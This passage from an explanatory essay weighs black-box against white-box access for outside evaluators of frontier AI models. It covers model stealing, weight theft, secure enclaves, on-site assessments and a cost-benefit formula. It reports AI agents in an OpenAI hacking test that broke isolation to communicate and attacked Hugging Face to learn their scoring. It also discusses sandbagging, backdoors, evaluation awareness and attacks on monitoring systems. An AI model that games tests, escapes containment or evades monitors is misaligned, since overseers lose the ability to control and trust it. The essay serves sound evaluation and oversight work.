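| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
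| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were right. The researchers chose not to recover the last layer of the three newer models, to protect the weights.

The attack is cheap but recovers very little of the model. The last layer holds about 2 percent of the weights in LLaMA 7B and 0.4 percent in the 65-billion-weight version, and nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a way to detect a bottleneck one layer further down, a modest advance after two years.

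OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Every version of the attack needs the bias setting, so a developer can avoid most of the risk by giving testers log-probabilities without that setting. The testers would still need far fewer requests than if they could only read replies. Some tests require the complete scores, which directly reveal the model's width. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract with the evaluator could plausibly deal with that risk.

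### More copies, more targets

Theft of the weights would be much worse. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) sort the threats to remote testing by the attacker's capability, on a five-step scale like RAND's, and by how deliberate the act is. The threats range from someone accidentally posting an access key online, to criminals tricking evaluators into revealing their passwords, to a state agency breaking into the evaluator's systems to steal the weights.

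Leaked keys can stay valid for months, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, and an attacker who gets deep access might copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Testing a model for backdoors could therefore expose it to new ones if the access is badly protected.

A government that keeps its own copy of a model creates another target for theft. Suppose the developer has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and an agency with a copy has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is 6.9 percent, more than three times the developer's risk alone. If the agency deletes its copy after a month, the combined risk for the year falls to about 2.4 percent.

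The depth of access is a poor guide to how much protection it needs, because black-box testing can be dangerous too. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and so could anyone who stole the evaluator's password, even with no special skill with model internals. By contrast, someone who stole access to the log-probabilities of a model that still refused harmful requests would gain very little.

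A test can also do harm when nobody steals anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also reports that about 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. An agency that runs a strong hacking model on its own machines has to contain the model as well as protect it from theft.

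### The tester has secrets too

Most proposals for secure access protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that testers also need protection, and they define the problem with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things the other way round. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

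P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator needs some things that the owner wants to hide, such as the model's activations. The owner also wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch the test, which reveals the evaluator's questions.

Testers want to hide their questions from developers for much the same reasons that governments keep a hacking benchmark secret. A developer that knows exactly how a test works can improve its score without making the model safer, even if it has not seen the questions. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself.

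Some developers promise certain customers not to store any data, but an evaluator may be unable to verify this. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions, because a leak of those would do less harm than a leak of their fully secret ones.

Keeping test methods secret from developers also hinders testers. After an early evaluation by METR, then part of ARC, Anthropic's researchers said they could have helped METR find more if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers more information about the test. But keeping the test secret would leave evaluators spending time rediscovering what the company already knows, a serious drawback when they have only a few days.

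### Interfaces that keep the model in place

The simplest way to give deeper access is to leave the model on the developer's servers and let testers run more kinds of computation there:

1. The tester writes a request, for example to run a prompt, record the activations at layer 40 and subtract a certain pattern from them.
2. The developer's software checks that the request uses only permitted operations. In a stricter version, an employee reads the tester's code and approves it.
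3. The code runs on the developer's servers, next to the model.
4. Only the agreed results go back to the tester.

This is "de facto white-box" access, which allows almost any white-box test without a copy of the weights, but testers cannot hide their questions.

Where the tester's code runs matters because activations take up a lot of space. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the activations from one request of 1,000 tokens take up about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Developers can make weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves their servers. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about three months, but sending out the activations from that one request would take nearly three hours. If the tester's code analyses the activations on the server and returns only a short summary, the limit barely slows the testing.

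Having a person approve each experiment can slow testing, because testers usually choose the next experiment after seeing the result of the last one. If every approval took a working day, 20 rounds would use up the EU Code's 20 business days.

The software for such interfaces already exists, and the main thing missing is the developers' permission. Tlaie and Farrell mention NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, two projects that let researchers examine the internals of large models.

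A similar arrangement can work for training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI in which outsiders could query a private dataset without access to the sensitive data itself. This would help an auditor check whether a particular document was in the data, but it would be less helpful in a search for poisoned documents, because the auditor would not know what to query.

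### Secure enclaves

Someone has to take a risk in an ordinary test, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out. Either the developer sends its model to the evaluator, or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer. A secure enclave could spare them both. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. A test might run as follows:

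1. The two sides agree on a program for the test, and the hardware confirms to both that it has loaded exactly that program.
2. The developer sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted.
3. The program decrypts them inside the enclave and runs the model.
4. Only the results that both sides agreed to release come out.

The tester cannot explore freely, because testing a new idea halfway through may require a new program and a new agreement. The most capable attackers may also be able to work out secrets from a processor's timing or power use.

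Enclaves are still at an early stage. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues) describes a small pilot by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early work of this kind could run only a benchmark, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture. These early tests were therefore more private black-box tests. A program inside an enclave could also read activations, but the pilot did not test that. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the data that goes into a test, though they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. OpenMined has announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, which suggests that size may no longer be the main obstacle.

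Purely mathematical protections are further from practical use. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a reported result is correct without revealing the model, but the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined assume that the developer sees the whole test.

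A less technical solution is a neutral third party that both sides trust with their secrets. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to assess models might serve as that third party. Developers would have to give up some control, and the third party's copy of the model would be another target for attackers.

### Working on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell called on-site testing the preferred format in March 2025, because sensitive material never has to leave the developer's control. But they considered it unfeasible for the time being, since AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and states might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Voluntary visits seemed more realistic to them. A year later, embedded evaluators assessed a frontier developer's internal systems for the first time.

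In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. They can use white-box tools, test live systems and question the people who built them. The company can vet the evaluators, give them company laptops, limit their accounts to what they need, log their activity and check their notes before they leave. Evaluators normally cannot take copies away. They also cannot easily hide their questions from the company, because it owns the laptops and keeps the logs, so an agency with a classified test would still need an enclave or its own copy of the model.

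In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. METR considered another "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But one person could cover only part of the system. METR's public report does not mention any test of whether staff reviewed alarms in time, or any formal procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix something.

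The assessment at OpenAI was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, planned to spend two days there at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to resolve questions and gaps in the data, so they spent six days on site altogether. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read themselves. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits, mostly to run AI agents that analysed the material but were often unreliable.

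Wijk and colleagues could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. The company's own investigation, its planned fixes and a later break-in to its own systems were all out of scope. The investigators took no payment and report that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they note. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their editing decisions reflected a concern that other companies might stop inviting investigators.

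A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a thorough investigation requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The visits to OpenAI did not fully allow at least the first two.

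METR announced on 22 October that, in a third exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

By September both companies had promised evaluators more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

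Charnock, Williams and colleagues want continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. American nuclear regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the staff, so colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings. The arrangement would still be voluntary.

### What the weights cannot show

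Studying a model's internals can't answer questions about the company that developed it, such as whether a thief could steal the weights. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that checking this may require attacking the developer's live security systems, which is impossible through a remote interface.

Another question is whether safeguards work in practice as the developer describes them. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote testers, but the real systems change constantly, so the replica would soon be out of date.

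The finished weights also don't fully show how the model developed. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. A model may later stop expressing such thoughts but keep the underlying tendency, which a test of the final version could then miss. Evaluators with access to earlier versions could see the change and look for its cause in the training data. They could test those versions remotely, but developers may be more willing to show the training data on site.

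The published embedded assessments have focused mainly on how companies monitor their own AI agents. None has tested for biological weapons capabilities or looked for a backdoor, so their value for those purposes is unproven. Employees may also speak less freely when evaluators are present, and interviews can't reveal a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about. On-site evaluators could at least check who had been able to change the weights and training data, using records that the developer might refuse to share off site.

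## How should a threat model decide between the two?

Deeper access costs money and staff time, and it can put a model's weights at risk, so testers need a way to tell when it is worth having. A short calculation can turn a threat model into that decision. The harm to expect from a flaw that a test might miss is:

expected harm = p × m × e × H

Here p is the chance that the flaw exists, and m is the chance that the test misses it. e is the chance that somebody exploits a missed flaw before anyone fixes it, and H is the harm they do. Experiments with known flaws give a rough estimate of m, while e depends mostly on the release route, reporting and monitoring.

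A white-box test helps by making m smaller. It pays when the harm it prevents is greater than its extra cost, C:

p × e × H × (m_black − m_white) > C

The numbers that follow are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, which a black-box test would miss 50 percent of the time and a white-box test 30 percent. The harm would be 100 times the extra cost of the white-box test, so H = 100 and C = 1. The harm that the white-box test prevents is then:

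0.2 × e × 100 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 4e

On a hosted service with good monitoring, e might be 0.05. The white-box test would then prevent harm worth 0.2, a fifth of its cost, so a black-box test is enough. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them or see how people use them, and e might be 0.9. The white-box test would then prevent harm worth 3.6, which is 3.6 times its cost. The white-box test is worth its cost when e is above 0.25.

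C is also lower when the developer plans to publish the weights, because a leak would only reveal what will soon be public. C stays above zero because the developer might cancel publication after a bad result and would then need the weights to have stayed secret. If C falls to 0.5, the white-box test is worth running whenever e is above 0.125.

### How far to trust the calculation

Even when e is as low as 0.05, the white-box test is worth running if H is above 500. For a hosted model, a developer might reasonably settle for black-box tests of whether it helps with petty fraud, but want white-box tests of whether it helps with biological weapons.

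The value of e must also fit the flaws that the test misses. These are likely to be subtle, so monitoring may miss them too, and e may be much higher for them than for flaws in general. A backdoor is the extreme case, because the person who planted it already knows how to use it and the victims' conversations look normal.

Other corrections make the white-box test less attractive. Finding a flaw prevents harm only if the developer then fixes it or holds the model back. If that happens half the time, the break-even value of e doubles to 0.5. False alarms also raise C. If the test wrongly flags 10 percent of sound models, and each false alarm causes a delay that costs 5, C rises by 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. False alarms are a realistic worry, since the investigators in UK AISI's sandbagging exercise suspected all three harmless models.

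Testers will often have no good estimate of p, especially for backdoors. They can instead calculate how likely the flaw must be for the white-box test to be worth its extra cost. Suppose a backdoor in a government's model would do harm of 1,000, with e at 0.9. A black-box test would miss it 99 percent of the time and a white-box test 70 percent, at an extra cost of 5. The white-box test is worth running if p is above 5 / (0.9 × 1,000 × 0.29), or about 2 percent. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 3 percent or 30 percent would reach the same decision, because both figures are above that threshold.

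### Paying for one step at a time

Testers can move from black-box to white-box access in stages. EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, which means, among other things, that a less burdensome measure would not work equally well. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI testing and suggests starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more burdensome ones only if the results are worrying or unclear.

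For hacking, testers could start with HonestCyberEval, a benchmark that shows the model which code contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success proves little, so testers would then move on to BountyBench, which is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and perhaps to CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities but appears to cost the most. However, a sandbagging model could fail the easy test on purpose and never face the harder ones. Fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers first would be a fairly cheap precaution.

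The same approach works for access. Suppose that fine-tuning through an interface lowers m from 0.5 to 0.35 and costs 0.3, and that full white-box access lowers it further to 0.3 and costs another 0.7. With p and H as before, these are the results:

| e | Harm prevented by adding fine-tuning (cost 0.3) | Further harm prevented by white-box access (cost 0.7) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Black-box |
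| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Grey-box |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | White-box |

Some evidence suggests that returns diminish like this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to recognise lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They scored the probes on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. Access to the activations of the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, but each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Except with the Mistral model, a developer could have given testers only that one layer with little loss in detection.

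### Five releases

The table applies this reasoning to five kinds of release.

| Release | Weakness to assume | How the model and news of its flaws spread | Monitoring and repair | Least access that would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update to a hosted model | The update has weakened a refusal or a filter | Through the developer's service; outsiders report flaws to the developer | Developer sees all use and can repair every copy at once | Black-box, with safeguards on, plus a helpful-only version |
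| Hosted model with a jump in hacking ability, going first to partners | Testers underestimate the ability, or an intruder gets in through a partner | Through partners; operators of vulnerable networks may hear late | Logs and bans, but honest security work also sets off alarms | Black-box, on the partners' version and a helpful-only one; fine-tuning if the model fails |
| Model that customers can fine-tune | Retraining removes refusals or restores suppressed knowledge | Through the service, in many altered versions; methods spread online | Developer can screen uploads, but harmless data can also weaken safeguards | Grey-box, with the customers' fine-tuning tools |
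| Open-weight model | Retraining by any method, now or years later | Through downloads and altered copies; attackers can read public reports of flaws | No monitoring and no recall | White-box, before publication |
| Model of uncertain origin bought by a government | A backdoor or a secret loyalty | On the government's own network; perhaps only the attacker knows of the flaw | Only what the agency does itself | White-box, plus training records |

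For a minor update, p is low because testers have already examined the earlier version. If p is 0.05, a white-box test of a well-monitored hosted model prevents harm worth only 0.05. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest AL1, their black-box level, for minor updates and for new models that pose little systemic risk. However, it can be hard to tell whether an update is minor. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems, which the earlier version had failed. Testers should therefore repeat the main capability tests and compare the results with those of the last fully evaluated version, so that they notice when small increases add up.

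The partner-first release resembles that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic shared the model with 50 organisations, and the White House opposed its plan to add another 70, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. If each organisation had an independent 1 percent chance of letting an intruder in, the expansion would have raised the chance of at least one intrusion from 39 to 70 percent. A test deep enough for the first 50 organisations might therefore be too shallow for all 120.

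If such a model takes over a test network, deeper access cannot strengthen the proof, and testers should spend their remaining time on the partners' filters. If the model fails, they should fine-tune it to check that the failure is real. Charnock and colleagues suggest their grey-box level, AL2, for significant jumps in ability. This is a sensible default because testers have to negotiate access before they know whether the model will succeed. They should ask for white-box access if the developer cannot show that its weights are safe from foreign intelligence services.

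Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model when customers can. The choice of training data matters, because *TamperBench* found that the most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on examples that combine a jailbreak with a harmful answer. The developer's upload filter might catch such examples, so testers should submit them through the same filter that customers face.

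Testing an open-weight model takes more than one attempt at retraining it. *TamperBench* tries many training settings for each attack on each model, because an attack that fails at one setting may work at another. Testers who try only one setting could conclude that a model is robust when the attack was just badly tuned. But a white-box test is not justified, even for a model with published weights, if the model is too weak to do much damage. With H at 20 instead of 100 and e as high as 0.9, the test would prevent harm worth 0.72, which is less than the test costs.

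The choice is hardest for a government buying a model of uncertain origin. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests alone are "insufficient for national security needs" and want white-box tests combined with audits of the training data. They are right that queries are unlikely to find a well-made backdoor, but white-box tests often miss one too. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a backdoor that would do harm of 1,000, with e at 0.9. If a black-box test would miss it 95 percent of the time and a white-box test 80 percent, the expected harm is about 43 with the black-box test and 36 with the white-box test.

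The agency might gain more by limiting what the model can do. If it confined the model to narrow tasks on an isolated machine and checked the results, e might fall to 0.2. The expected harm would then be 9.5 with a black-box test alone and 8 with a white-box test as well. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such restrictions, and also suggest buying models from several developers so that staff can check one against another. But a closely confined model may be much less useful, so an agency that wants to give its model wide powers has more reason to insist on the weights and training records.

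### The case against black-box testing

Casper and colleagues would object to the first two rows of the table. They argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, even if the public will only ever be able to prompt the model. They give five reasons, and later evidence supports some better than others.

Their first reason is that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss jailbreaks and backdoors. Research on hidden behaviour has strongly supported this. For example, Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed a planted loyalty, and Goldwasser and colleagues produced a proof about undetectable backdoors. The argument is weaker when testers only need to show that a model can do something.

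They also point out that black-box testers cannot study the parts of a system separately, for example by testing a filter apart from the model behind it. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that access to separate parts is very useful. But testers can get some of this access if the developer switches the filters off, and Charnock and colleagues still count that as black-box.

Third, the results depend on the testers' questions, and a developer that knows the questions can correct those answers without correcting the model. Goyal and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final answer did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Their average result rose by 0.08 when they could also see the raw score behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the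 last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first hidden layer. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

The fourth reason is that a model's own explanation of its behaviour may have little to do with the real cause. The experiments on hidden objectives support this, since asking the model directly never revealed its objective under realistic conditions.

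Finally, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests reveal failures but not their causes, so developers may train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying fault. The evidence for this is weaker, because Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to reports from government testers who apparently had not seen any activations.

Casper and colleagues also make a positive case for white-box access. Gradients help testers find nonsense strings that defeat a model's safeguards and that no person would think of typing. Attackers can sometimes find such a string on an open model and then use it on a closed one, and several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. Black-box testers should therefore try attacks developed on open models.

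Looking inside a model might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose testers worry that a model panders to users' politics. They could show many conversations in which it does not. It would be more convincing to show that no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, since a model can hardly respond to a difference it does not represent.

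Of these benefits, fine-tuning to find dormant abilities has the best support, from experiments by Che and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues. The evidence for reading activations is mixed. On AuditBench, good prompting tools beat the original white-box ones. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, however, probes scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90).

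*Computation, not weight access* (2026) reached the opposite result for small networks that make clinical predictions. An AI auditor with a calculation tool did equally well whether or not it could see the weights. The largest of these networks had 38,401 weights. Queries can probably map such a simple network quite thoroughly, but not a language model that has billions of weights and accepts any text.

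The evidence supports Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access when testing for backdoors and suppressed abilities, but not for every test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) more cautiously states that evaluators may need grey-box or white-box access for high-stakes questions. Casper and colleagues call white-box access necessary but not sufficient for rigour, and warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public to trust an unsafe system. Testers who use only black-box access should therefore say so when they publish a reassuring result.

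### Matching access to risk

Charnock and colleagues come closer to the step-by-step approach. They suggest AL3, their white-box level, either when abilities take a large step forward and the release decision depends on the evaluation, or when technical protections can make white-box access safe. They leave it to future work to set out exactly when evaluators need deeper access.

The calculation suggests that their scheme should give more weight to the release route. Their levels depend mainly on how much more capable the new model is, which affects p and H, but the release route can change e just as much. An open-weight model with a modest jump in ability may need a deeper test than a hosted model with a large one. Charnock and colleagues point out that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Any value of m_white for a closed frontier model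 is therefore a guess based on smaller, open ones.

Developers object to deeper access on grounds of security and speed. When Google lobbied the EU over its draft AI Act in 2021, it argued that methods such as examining inputs and outputs would always be better than source code access for checking an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The security objection is a reason to include the risk of theft in C, and the result depends heavily on how testers get access. Consider a hosted model with e at 0.05 and H at 1,000, for which the white-box test prevents harm worth 2. Suppose theft of the weights would cause a loss of 200. If a government copy adds 4.9 percentage points to the chance of theft over a year, C rises from 1 to 10.8 and the test is not worth doing. If the agency deletes the copy after a month, adding only 0.4 points, C is 1.8 and the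 test is just worth doing. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers could lower C further.

Speed is a good reason not to run a white-box test on every small update, but a weaker reason to refuse one for a major release, because deeper access can also save time. Without that access, the lie-detection probes needed 30 times as many transcripts to come close to their performance with one hidden layer. Developers also cannot always replace white-box access with something else. According to Charnock and colleagues, backdoors remain very hard to find with black-box access even if evaluators have the full training data.

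### When the threat model is wrong

A test that suits its threat model can still miss dangers the threat model omits. Many threat models, for example, cover only harm after release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model could do harm before then, through theft, misuse by staff or the actions of misaligned agents, and urged companies to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely in-house. The Hugging Face break-in eighteen months later, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, was harm of this kind.

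As with prompting, testers who assume the wrong kind of deception can miss the real one even when they can see every layer of the model. Goyal and colleagues trained lie-detection probes on models instructed to deceive, then tried them on other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the others. In one new setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had adapted too closely to the old kind.

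Some doubts can go straight into the calculation. Suppose testers treat a model as hosted, with e at 0.05, but there is a chance q that someone steals the weights, which would raise e to 0.9. The average is then:

e = 0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q

In the original example, where the break-even point is 0.25, the white-box test is worth running if q is above 24 percent. If the harm is three times as large, that threshold falls to 4 percent. Testers therefore do not need to be confident that a theft will happen before they prepare for one.

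This does not help with a danger that nobody has listed. One precaution is to give testers more access than the expected attacker has. This safety margin protects against new ways of drawing out an ability that testers already fear, but it would not alert them to an ability they had never thought to test. Che and colleagues' experiment supports using such a margin, because fine-tuning usually recovered at least as much knowledge as a text attack that most of the models had not encountered. Three underlying patterns also explained 89 percent of the variation in how well the experiment's 11 attacks worked. Attacks that look very different thus seem to exploit related weaknesses, which gives some reason to hope that a new attack will too.

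Another precaution is white-box spot checks on hosted models that would normally get only a black-box test. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run both kinds of test on every saved version of a model. Random checks by outsiders would be a cheaper alternative. Suppose outsiders check one release in five, and each check has a 70 percent chance of finding a fault that persists from one release to the next, such as a compromised training process. They would have a 78 percent chance of finding it within ten releases, at a fifth of the cost of checking them all. They would usually miss a fault that appears in only one release.

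Spot checks would also show whether the assumed value of m was realistic, by revealing some of the flaws that black-box tests had missed. Testers could measure m more directly with planted flaws. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. If testers then searched those models without knowing what the companies had done, the share of planted flaws they missed would be an estimate of m.

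The third precaution is to revise the threat model when something goes wrong or the release plan changes. Mougan and colleagues argue that an evaluation should reflect the latest estimate of a model's risk, which can change throughout the model's life. Suppose a developer assumes that attackers will exploit only 5 percent of missed flaws before it can fix them, but they exploit two of the first four. If the assumption were right, the chance of attackers exploiting at least two of four would be only 1.4 percent. The developer should raise its estimate of e, and a white-box test may now be worth doing on a model that has already passed a black-box one. Similarly, if a developer decides to publish the weights of a model that it tested as a hosted service, the old result no longer covers the release.

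Later revisions help only if someone can still act on them. Testers should therefore allow the widest safety margin for open-weight models and for biological weapons, where they may learn from an incident what they missed but have no way to undo the harm.
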